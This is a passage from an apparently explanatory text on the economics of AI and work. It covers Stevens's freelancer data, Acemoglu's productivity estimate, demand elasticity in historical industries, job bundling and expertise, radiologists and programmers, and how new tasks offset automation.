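We can't tell from these totals whether AI replaced the freelancers, so Stevens sorted firms by how much of their budget went to freelancers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Firms that relied more on freelancers had more to gain from AI. By late 2025, the most reliant quarter of firms had cut freelancers' share of spending by 15 percentage points relative to the least reliant quarter, and had raised AI's share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that these firms spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work, and concludes that AI did the work 20 to 25 times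 more cheaply. These figures don't quite match, since 3 cents on the dollar is a factor of about 33, and 0.8 points against 15 is a factor of about 19.

The next most reliant quarter of firms spent 30 cents on AI for each dollar they cut, a ratio of about 3.3. With a labour share of 60%, a ratio of 20 to 25 would raise wages by 1.3% to 1.6% for each percentage point of tasks automated, while a ratio of 3.3 would lower them by about 0.5%. Stevens thinks the truth is probably between the two estimates, so it is unclear whether wages would rise or fall.

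There are several reasons to doubt the higher figure. The firms that relied most on freelancers were spending unusually heavily on them in late 2021, so some of the later drop may have been a return to normal. The data leave out the cost of employees who write the prompts and check the results, and of any engineers or computing services that a firm needs to run AI in-house. They also leave out AI that firms buy from Google, Microsoft or Meta. But firms also use AI subscriptions for work that freelancers never did, which would make AI look more expensive as a replacement than it is.

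Freelance jobs also suit AI better than most, because a logo or a translated page is a self-contained piece of work that a firm can order from either a person or a machine. Most jobs inside a firm are harder to separate from the work around them, so savings there are likely to be smaller.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

In 2024 Acemoglu used early trial results to estimate how much AI would add to the economy over ten years. His estimate was much lower than most forecasts at the time and became the standard sceptical one. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) bases the estimate on Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes existing tasks cheaper, the theorem implies that the economy's productivity rises by roughly the share of its tasks affected multiplied by the average fall in their cost.

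Acemoglu took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and another that firms would find about 23% of those worth automating within ten years. Multiplying them gives 4.6% of tasks. He then averaged the savings in two early trials, Noy and Zhang's and the one in customer support, to get a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total saving was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu treated this as an upper limit because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success.

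In the wage formula, the smaller the productivity gain from a given amount of automation, the worse the effect on wages. A 27% saving means that labour costs about 1.4 times as much as AI, well inside the so-so range. If AI replaced workers in all of the 4.6% of tasks, with a labour share of 60% and no additional machines, wages would fall by about 6%. This is a worst case, because Acemoglu's own calculation includes tools that help workers as well as tools that replace them.

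Later evidence has made both inputs outdated. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to pay for a system built for one purpose, whereas a general-purpose language model needs much less adapting. The 27% was based on chat assistants from 2023 and earlier, before firms had agents that could carry out whole tasks. The expectation that harder work would benefit less also looks weaker. In one trial that Fruits and Stout describe, law students using AI finished complex legal assignments 50% to 130% faster and produced better work.

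Fruits and Stout also report a 2025 estimate from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon and Smetters estimated there that AI would affect about 10% of American GDP in the short run and 15% within two decades, with labour-cost savings of 25% that could rise to 40%. Putting those numbers into Acemoglu's method gives a productivity gain of about 1.3% at first and 3.2% later, two to five times his figure.

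Even these estimates may be too low, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes in cost. If AI did the same 4.6% of tasks at a twentieth of the cost of people (close to Stevens's higher estimate) and stayed that cheap as its use spread, the output formula with sigma at 1 would give a gain of about 14%.

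## When cheaper production increases the need for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo derive their wage formula for an economy that makes a single product. Real industries differ in how much more their customers buy when prices fall, so the same saving in labour can shrink the workforce in one industry and enlarge it in another. Most people also do several tasks at work, and a machine that takes over one can make their time on the others worth more.

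### How much more customers buy

The demand elasticity is the percentage by which sales of a product rise when its price falls by one per cent. Suppose a new technology cuts the labour needed for each unit by 20%. If labour is the only cost and firms compete, the price also falls by 20%. An industry that employed 100 people to make 100 units then changes like this:

| Demand elasticity | Units sold | Workers needed |
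|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy more, but not enough to offset the labour saved on each unit, and about one job in nine disappears. At an elasticity of 2, the same technology increases the workforce by a quarter. When labour per unit falls by 1%, employment changes by (elasticity − 1)%, so it rises only if the elasticity is above one. If labour is the only cost, everything customers spend on the product goes to its workers, so at a given wage employment rises if and only if total spending on the product rises.

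Cheaper production can increase the need for workers only if the price falls with the cost of labour. Suppose a technology cuts the labour needed per unit by 20%. A firm with few rivals may keep its price unchanged and take the saving as profit, in which case employment falls by the full 20%, however sensitive demand is to price. Even if the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls by only 10% when labour is half the cost. Sales must still rise by 25% to keep everyone in work, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.1. The cost of the new machines raises the required elasticity further.

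### Textiles, steel and cars

During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold. The industry still needed about three times as much labour at the end, because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, estimated how the demand elasticity changed over time in this industry and two others:

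| Industry | Innovation that began rapid growth | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | Power loom, 1814 | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | Bessemer process, 1856 | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | Ford's assembly line, 1913 | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

All three industries added workers for decades while productivity rose quickly, then lost them as productivity kept rising. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused some of these losses, especially from the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

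Bessen's explanation for the reversal draws on Jules Dupuit, a nineteenth-century French engineer who noticed that people value different uses of the same product differently. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, people buy it for only a few uses, so a price cut adds many new ones. Once it is cheap, they already have cloth for nearly every use they want, so further cuts add few.

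A made-up market shows how this produces a rise and then a fall. Suppose people have uses for 10 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10 a yard, and they buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Labour is the only cost and an hour of work costs 1, so a price of 8 means each yard takes 8 hours.

| Price per yard | Yards sold | Hours of work | Demand elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
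| 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 0.09 |

As the price falls from 8 to 5 the industry needs more labour, and below 5 it needs less. The last row matters for AI because it shows that a big enough improvement can skip the growth phase altogether. At a price of 8 the elasticity is 4, so a small price cut would increase the need for labour. But a technology that cut labour per yard by 90% in one go would take the price straight to 0.8, and hours of work would fall by more than half. Bessen argues that where demand is elastic, faster technical change creates jobs faster. In this market that holds only until the price reaches 5.

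Bessen limits the argument to ten or twenty years, because markets may become saturated and because AI may come to replace whole occupations, in which case demand for the product would no longer help the people who used to make it. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen counts only one, lift operator, that automation had largely eliminated by 2010. One reason to expect complete replacement to stay rare was that the AI of the late 2010s failed badly at many things people do, but that reason is much weaker now.

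The elasticities are rough and the model leaves out close substitutes, although it tracks employment well until imports reduce the number of jobs. A more serious limit is that all three industries boomed, so they show that automation and job growth can happen together, but not how often they do. Farming is a counterexample from the same period. Its share of employment fell while labour productivity in American grain grew by 2.3% to 2.6% a year between the middle and the end of the nineteenth century, not much slower than in cotton textiles.

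### From farms to factories

When a product becomes cheaper but people don't want much more of it, they spend the savings on other things. The industries that make those things may pay workers a larger or smaller share of their income, known as the labour share. The composition effect is the change in labour demand when activity moves between industries with different labour shares.

When reapers and harvesters cut labour's share of American farm income from 33% to 17%, farming was about a third of the economy. Industry, which was growing, paid 47% of its income to workers in 1850 and 55% by 1890, as Acemoglu and Restrepo report. To see how much each change matters, treat everything outside farming as industry, and suppose that farming shrinks from a third of the economy to a fifth:

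| Step | Farm labour share | Industry labour share | Farming's part of the economy | Overall labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 47% | 1/3 | 42% |
| Farms mechanise | 17% | 47% | 1/3 | 37% |
| Activity moves to industry | 17% | 47% | 1/5 | 41% |
| Industry's own labour share rises | 17% | 55% | 1/5 | 47% |

In this simplified economy, the composition effect recovers about four of the five points that displacement took away. The rest of the recovery comes from the reinstatement effect, the creation of new kinds of work in factories and offices. Output also grew throughout, so total pay rose by more than the labour share did.

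The composition effect helps workers only if the industries that grow pay a larger share of their income to labour than the industries that shrink. Between 1987 and 2017 much American economic activity moved from manufacturing to services, but Acemoglu and Restrepo find that this hardly changed labour demand, because the two sectors had similar labour shares. The effect can also be negative. If AI made legal and accounting work much cheaper and customers spent the savings on housing, most of the money would go to property owners. Even when a strong composition effect raises demand for workers overall, the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the farm jobs.

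### When the remaining tasks become worth more

Similarly, if software takes over half of someone's job, the person may become twice as useful at the other half, or the employer may need half as many people.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production as a series of essential steps in which one weak step spoils the whole product. He called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb apply the theory to automation in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks.

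An adviser might have ten hours for each client and spend five on research and five on giving advice. If the quality of each task is the hours spent on it divided by five, and the value of the work is the two qualities multiplied together, the value starts at 1 × 1 = 1. If AI does the research as well as the adviser did, the adviser can spend all ten hours on advice, which raises both the quality of the advice and the value of the work to 2. Even if the AI's research is only 80% as good, the value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Handing over the research makes the work, and each hour the adviser spends on it, more valuable as long as the AI's research is more than half as good as the adviser's. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

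This depends on whether the extra time is useful. If a client can't benefit from more than five hours of advice, the adviser will use the spare five hours to serve someone else. Labour per client then halves, and whether there is work for all the advisers again depends on the elasticity of demand.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, points out that lawyers might then have less legal work instead, and that there might be fewer of them. If quality didn't improve, each lawyer could serve ten times as many clients, so clients would have to buy ten times as much legal work for all the lawyers to keep their jobs.

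The tasks must also be hard to separate. *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, describes most jobs as bundles of tasks that someone has to perform together, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) explains their argument that AI can take a task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower human job, while tasks that depend strongly on each other stay together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the gain from automation depends on where the exposed tasks fall in the workflow as well as how many there are. One plausible reason is that AI can do several consecutive steps with one check at the end, whereas scattered steps need a handover each time.

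### Expert and inexpert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on whether it removes the easier or the harder tasks. In their model, people can work in an occupation only if they can do all of its remaining tasks. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones, so their pay rises and fewer people qualify. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls.

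Their main example compares how computers partly automated the work of American accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them the harder problems. Stock systems and handheld scanners took over the inventory clerks' tracking and pricing of goods and left them the counting and stocking.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
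|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation. If hours per person did not change, multiplying pay by employment roughly gives each group's total wage bill, which fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks. So although an hour of accounting clerks' work became more valuable, overall demand for their work did not rise, and the higher pay went to fewer people.

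To test the argument more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They counted a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday English and belong to a particular field. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that when an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%, while employment shrank in occupations that needed more expertise. Separately, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

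The example of the clerks is less clear-cut than the wider pattern. Autor and Thompson's model assumes a demand elasticity above one, and they acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become fewer because firms did not need more bookkeeping. Inventory clerks worked in a business that was also growing for other reasons, such as online shopping. The pattern across 303 occupations is harder to explain in these ways, though it is still a correlation.

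Their model also assumes that the remaining tasks stay in the same occupation, but employers can redesign jobs. Gans (2026) models this in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* and shows that redesign can eliminate the less expert role that used to perform the automated task, while the senior worker keeps their job and works with the machine.

### AI inside American firms

Using two centuries of patents, Schmidt and colleagues found that exposure to new technology reduced an occupation's employment less when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues tested the same idea on AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025). Three researchers worked on both studies.

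Hampole and colleagues searched the online profiles of staff at American listed companies for people who build AI tools for their employer, and used a language model to extract more than a million uses of AI from the job descriptions. They matched these uses to the official list of tasks for each occupation, which gave a separate measure of exposure for each occupation in each firm. An accountant at a bank and an accountant at a supermarket chain can therefore have different exposure. In firms where a task's AI exposure was one standard deviation higher, later job adverts asked for skills related to that task 2% less often, relative to other tasks. Hampole and colleagues take this as a sign that the tools mostly replaced people in those tasks.

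Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. To deal with this, the researchers used firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities each year. If one of those universities starts to produce more AI graduates, the firm can adopt AI more cheaply, for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects. The researchers used this to predict which firms would adopt AI, and used each occupation's exposure to AI at other firms to predict which jobs AI would affect.

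Over five years, an occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14.5% when its average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. The share rose by about 7.5% when exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, which fits the idea that workers moved their effort to their other tasks. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more. Well-paid jobs were the most exposed, and within firms their employment fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed jobs, but growth at the adopting firms slightly more than offset this. Occupations in business, finance and engineering still lost nearly 2% of their share of employment. Food preparation also lost share, because its employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

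Like the patent study, this one shows only relative effects, and adopting firms may have grown partly by taking business from rivals. The profiles also leave out AI that firms buy from outside. The data run from 2010 to 2023 and so cover mostly older kinds of AI, which firms built for particular purposes such as detecting fraud or forecasting sales. A general-purpose model can attempt most of the tasks in an office job. That raises the occupation's average exposure and spreads it more evenly across tasks, and according to these estimates both changes reduce demand for the occupation.

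### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. The next year a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review.

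Demand for radiologists rose instead. According to Fortune (2026), the United States had 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026, nearly 10% more than in 2022, and filled almost all of them, according to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026* (2026). Applicants were down 14% from their 2023 peak but still outnumbered the places.

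The bundle argument explains much of this. Radiologists also compare what they see with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report. The tools have not saved them much time so far. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow the work down, because someone has to check which of its detections are real. A practising radiologist made the same complaint to Issue Number One (2026), a news site at the City University of New York. The site cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively but only 46% thought their accuracy met expectations.

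Radiology is weaker evidence that cheaper production creates jobs. Demand for scans has grown largely because the population is ageing and doctors order more MRI and CT scans per patient. In the United States, insurers and public programmes set most of the fees, so saving radiologists' time does not automatically make scans cheaper and bring in more patients. Radiologists' high pay mainly reflects a shortage that AI has not yet relieved. *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the shortage is leading hospitals to buy AI to handle more scans, not to replace radiologists.

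Demand for radiologists would face a much harder test if AI could finish a report without a check. Gans suggests that hospitals might then combine the remaining work, consulting with other doctors and supervising the AI, in one broad role, or give consultation to a senior clinician and supervision to a specialist. In either case, the skill in reading images that supports a radiologist's pay today might be worth little.

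### Programmers

Programming is closer to the simple demand example. In the trial by Cui and colleagues, AI helped developers complete 26% more tasks a week, which means each task took about 21% less labour. That is almost the same saving as in the first table, where employment fell by 11% when the elasticity of demand was 0.5 and rose by 25% when it was 2.

The demand elasticity for software is hard to measure because firms write much of it for their own use and never sell it. It may be high, since many firms want programs they can't afford, as in the market for cloth when cloth was expensive. But developers now give whole tasks to AI agents, which can save far more than 21%. A high elasticity at today's cost of software is then less reassuring, for the same reason as in the cloth market when the price fell by 90%.

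Under the expertise argument, AI should affect senior and junior programmers differently. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding may be an inexpert task for a senior engineer and an expert one for a junior developer. If AI takes it over, seniors can spend more time on design and deciding what to build, and their work becomes more valuable. Juniors lose the skill that set them apart, so by the same logic their jobs should become easier to enter, employ more people and pay less.

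The early evidence fits the prediction for seniors better than the one for juniors. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* found that firms that adopted AI shifted towards experienced staff. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development. Gans's model of redesigned jobs explains this more easily, since firms can keep the senior role and use AI for the work the junior one did. Employing fewer juniors also reduces the future supply of senior developers, though firms may not notice this for some years.

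Senior engineers' work can also change a lot while their employment stays steady. Gans gives the example of an engineer who uses AI to spend less time on documentation, support requests and routine debugging, and puts the time saved into improving a tool. The engineer's pay and paid hours may stay the same, so payroll data would show almost none of this change.

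## New tasks for people: the reinstatement effect

When cloth or software gets cheaper, growing demand gives people more of the work they already do, but it does not create new tasks to replace the automated ones. If automation were the only kind of technical change, people would by now be crowded into a small and shrinking set of old tasks, and labour's share of income would have fallen steadily. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks prevented this. While machines took over spinning and harvesting in the nineteenth century, factories and railways created work for machinists, conductors, repairmen and managers.

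### What counts as a new task

A new task is work that production did not need before and that people perform better than machines. An old task under a new title does not count, and neither does more of an old task. If airlines hire more cabin crew because more people fly, demand for labour rises, but the crew do the same tasks as before.

Job titles are easier to count than tasks. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) used an index that the US Census Bureau keeps to classify the jobs people describe on their census forms. When the Bureau's coders repeatedly come across a job that fits no title in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The researchers compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and excluded titles that only reworded old ones, such as "software applications developer", since "software developer" was already there.

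The additions include airplane designer (1950), mental-health counselor (1970), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and sommelier (2010). New titles tend to be added late, because the Bureau waits until enough people do the job. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the next one, four decades before airplane designer entered the index.

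Few of these jobs are completely new activities. A solar panel electrician applies an old trade to new equipment, and fingernail technician became a separate title because a small market grew. The difference between a new task and more of an old one is therefore a matter of degree. Autor and colleagues draw the line based on whether the title adds a specialisation, a method or tool, or a training requirement.

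### Why new tasks always raise the demand for labour

In the task model, new tasks raise N, the top of the line of tasks. After the workshop bought its machine, people performed the tasks from 0.5 to 1. Suppose a redesigned product extends the top of the line to 1.1, so the bottom tenth, which machines performed, drops out. People now perform six tenths of the tasks, and labour's share recovers from 50% to 60%. Even if output stayed at 115, the wage would rise from 5.75 to 6.90.

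Output should rise as well, because a firm adopts a new task only if the human work costs less than the machine work it replaces. With sigma at 1 and a fixed stock of machines, the reasoning that gave the break-even point for automation now gives

change in log wage per unit of new tasks = ln(cost of old machine work / cost of new human work) + 1 / labour share

The first term is the productivity effect, which cannot be negative if firms adopt the task by choice. The second is the reinstatement effect, which is positive, so even a so-so new task raises wages. The second term in the formula for automation has a minus sign, which is why a so-so machine lowers them. With a labour share of 60%, new tasks that replace one percentage point of machine work raise the wage by at least 1.7%, however little money they save. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks raise labour demand for other values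 of sigma too.

Machine owners can lose. In the workshop, their income would fall from 57.5 to 46 if output stayed the same. The result also depends on how a new task is defined, because technology creates some new tasks that machines do better than people, such as automated detection, and these do not raise labour demand.

### The race between automation and new tasks

The model so far does not explain why inventors should create new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo's explanation, in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016; journal version 2018), is that firms invent whatever is most profitable. Automation raises productivity by more than wages, so human work becomes cheaper relative to what it produces, and inventions that use human work become more profitable.

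Suppose human work costs 10 a unit. One inventor can build a machine that does an existing task for 8, which saves 2. Another can design a service that needs a unit of human work and sells for 12, which earns 2. If automation elsewhere pushes the cost of human work down to 9, the machine saves only 1 and the service earns 3. Some inventors therefore switch from looking for ways to replace people to looking for new ways to employ them, and demand for labour recovers. In the model, this can keep the two kinds of invention advancing at the same pace indefinitely.

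The correction fails if machines are cheap enough. If the machine in the example did the task for 1, it would save 9 at the old wage and 8 at the new one, so it would still be far more profitable than the service. In the model, firms eventually automate every task if the long-run cost of renting machines is low enough relative to the wage.

The correction also depends on labour becoming cheaper. If a contract or a minimum wage holds pay up, employers cut staff instead, and inventors have less reason to look for new uses for people. Taxes can weaken the correction too. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the American tax code subsidises equipment and taxes employment, so automation costs a firm less than it costs the economy. They add that large technology companies have built their business on automation and small workforces, and that governments have cut support for long-term research,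 which new tasks need more than automation does because they take longer to bring returns. Workers may also lack the skills that new tasks need.

Automation may also have become easier, or ideas for new tasks may be running out. In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo thought skewed incentives were a more plausible problem, but that was before general-purpose language models made many office tasks easier to automate. In their plain-language summary, *The Race between man and machine* (2018), they acknowledge that the correcting force is not guaranteed to be strong enough.

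Even when the reinstatement effect is strong enough to offset displacement, the people who lose tasks may not be the ones who gain new tasks. In a version of their model with workers of different skill levels, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that inequality rises during a burst of either automation or new tasks.

### How much of today's work is new

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau added to its occupation index after 1940. The figure was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work.

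These numbers are estimates because public census data show only broad occupations. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method assumes that 5% of its workers hold them. This ignores the time it takes for a new title to gain workers. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, avoided the assumption by reading workers' own job descriptions, including confidential survey answers from 2011 to 2023. They found that 18.3% of workers held titles that had appeared since 1970, compared with about one in three under the older method.

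The direct count is probably somewhat low, because the researchers treated doubtful matches as old work and the index had no titles from after 2018. But if the older method overstates new work by as much over the longer period, the share of workers in job titles added after 1940 would be closer to a third than to 60%, which is still large.

New work has also shifted between occupations. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. People without a college education lost most of their new middle-paid work and gained new work mainly in health and personal services.

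### Where new work comes from and what it pays

If the race argument is right, automation should encourage new tasks somewhere in the economy, but they need not appear in the occupation that lost the old ones. To see where they do appear, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled what workers do, such as one for sorting mail, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation provides, such as a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails. Augmentation here means improving the range or quality of an occupation's output.

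New job titles appeared more often in occupations with more augmentation patents, but automation patents did not predict them. The result held when the researchers predicted patents from earlier breakthroughs, as Schmidt and colleagues did. Demand also affected how quickly new titles appeared, with competition from Chinese imports slowing them and changes in the population's age structure speeding them up in services where those changes raised demand.

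Public spending can have the same effect. During the Second World War the US government paid for large factories in some counties. Autor and colleagues found in a 2026 study that by 1950 the share of workers in new jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in these counties than in similar counties without such factories. There had been no difference in 1940. The national average share was 7.2%. Nearly all of the extra new work involved new technology, and many of the people who did it had lived in the same counties before the war.

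People in new jobs also earn more than people with old titles in the same occupation, industry and county who have similar education and experience. The gap is only about 1.8% on average, but it is larger for newer titles and for those linked to technology. The table gives it in log points, which are close to percentages:

| When the title entered the index | All new titles | Technology-linked titles | Other new titles |
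|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | About 0 | −1.3 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |

Autor and colleagues think the extra pay rewards expertise that is scarce at first and spreads later. Newer jobs may instead have been better paid from the start, since the data do not follow the same title over time. That is less likely because the pattern appears in both kinds of title. The extra pay may also reflect able people choosing new jobs. Workers who had been in new work in 1940 still earned about 1% more in 1950 than others with similar jobs and backgrounds, which suggests that some of them had gained lasting skills.

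If the extra pay does fade, the economy has to keep producing new tasks to protect wages. The new jobs also go disproportionately to young, well-educated people in cities, so they may not help an older worker whose tasks a machine now does.

### How economists infer the two effects from industry accounts

Job titles show that new work exists, but not whether it makes up for displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects from the accounts of American industries. They took the change in each industry's labour share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and machine costs would explain if sigma were 0.8. In their model, the remainder can come only from a change in who performs the tasks. They averaged the remainders over five years, counted the negative ones as displacement and the positive ones as reinstatement, and added up each group across industries.

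Suppose the labour share of one industry falls by 5%, with costs accounting for 1% and displacement for the remaining 4%. Another industry's labour share rises by 3%, with costs accounting for 1% and reinstatement for the remaining 2%. If the first industry has 40% of employment and the second 60%, then across both industries displacement is 1.6% and reinstatement is 1.2%, so labour demand falls by 0.4%.

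This assumes that an industry does not both automate and create new tasks in the same five years. An industry that lost 4% to machines and gained 3% from new tasks would appear to have 1% displacement and no reinstatement. If the rest of the method is sound, the estimates of both effects are therefore minimums.

| Average change per year, United States | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay per head of population | 2.5% | 1.33% |
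| Productivity effect | 2.4% | 1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | 0.47% | 0.35% |

Between 1947 and 1987, displacement and reinstatement cancelled out, and pay grew about as fast as output. After 1987 displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed down, which together reduced labour demand by about 10% over thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced labour demand by about 30%.

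Pay growth slowed mainly because productivity growth slowed. Annual growth in total pay per head fell by 1.17 percentage points. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.86 points of that fall, faster displacement for 0.22 and weaker reinstatement for 0.12. But new tasks also raise productivity, so a shortage of them may have caused some of the productivity slowdown.

### Rival explanations of the falling labour share

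When an industry's labour share changes and costs do not explain the change, the method counts it as displacement or reinstatement. Suppose a firm's output is worth 100, and it pays 60 to workers and 40 for machines. Its rivals leave the market, and it raises prices by 10% without losing sales. Its output is now worth 110, and labour's share has fallen from 60% to 54.5%. The method would record about 9% displacement, although no machine had taken over a task.

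Acemoglu and Restrepo replied to such doubts by checking their estimates against other evidence. Industries that used more robots, had more routine jobs or had installed more automated machinery showed larger shifts against labour. Industries with more new job titles, more new occupations or more tasks that workers described as newly important showed shifts towards labour. Imports of finished goods from China made no difference. Offshoring lowered the estimates, as expected, but it affected different industries from automation, so it did not weaken the link between automation and shifts against labour.

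They concede that changes in firms' power to raise prices, or in employers' power to hold down pay, would distort the results. In manufacturing, changes in employers' power should have hidden some displacement for part of the period, since Yeh and colleagues found that the gap between pay and marginal revenue product was shrinking there until the early 2000s.

Measurement is another problem. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, list several ways in which the statistics can exaggerate the fall:

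- American statisticians used to treat software and other intellectual property as a cost of production and now treat it as investment. This raises measured output, so wages become a smaller part of it. Under the old rules, labour's share is low but within the range of the past century.
- Computers and software wear out or become outdated quickly. If the cost of replacing them comes out of income first, labour's share of what remains in the corporate sector is also within its historical range.
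- Statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. Their method accounts for about a third of the apparent fall in the main official series.
- Business owners can report their own pay as profit to reduce their taxes, which explains about 1.6 percentage points of the fall in the corporate sector.

Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out self-employed income altogether, so the third problem does not affect their figures, but the others may.

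Grossman and Oberfield also review the proposed causes, which include technology, trade, the power of large firms, weaker unions and an ageing workforce. The effects estimated in the studies add up to many times the actual fall. Grossman and Oberfield think one reason is that different studies may be measuring the same underlying cause. Cheaper computing, for example, could both automate tasks and help the largest firms grow, and two studies could each count its whole effect. Another reason is that most studies compare industries or regions, and such comparisons cannot show what happens to wages and interest rates across the whole economy.

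The patent evidence, which does not depend on labour shares, supports the same conclusion as the decomposition. Autor and colleagues found that automation reduced demand for the affected occupations more strongly after 1980 than before, while the positive effect of augmentation did not grow. Their conclusion that automation may be outpacing augmentation is tentative because their measures are too rough to compare the sizes of the two effects. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the balance moved against labour after the 1980s, but the exact percentages are much less certain, and the split between displacement and reinstatement is the least certain.

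### Whether AI could take the new tasks too

All of this evidence comes from technologies that could do only some of what people do. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) treats work as a set of elementary skills and builds a model of wages on that idea. On this view, a new job is usually a new combination of old skills. A solar panel electrician reads diagrams, handles tools, climbs roofs and talks to customers, and people did each of those things long before solar panels. Once machines have all the elementary skills, they can do a new job as soon as it appears. In the task model, *I* would rise along with *N*, and new tasks would no longer reinstate anyone.

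The history of job titles supports the premise, since Autor and colleagues describe most new work as a development of existing activities. But the past may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. The power loom replaced one skill and left weavers' other skills in demand elsewhere, whereas an AI system that can read, write, calculate and plan replaces several at once. Most new professional work since 1980 has relied on those skills.

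One reply is that having the skills for a job doesn't mean knowing how to combine them. When a job is new, few people know how to do it well and nobody has written down the method, which is why the newest job titles pay more. People could keep an advantage while a job is new, even if machines take over later, but that advantage will be brief if AI can learn a new task from a description and a few examples.

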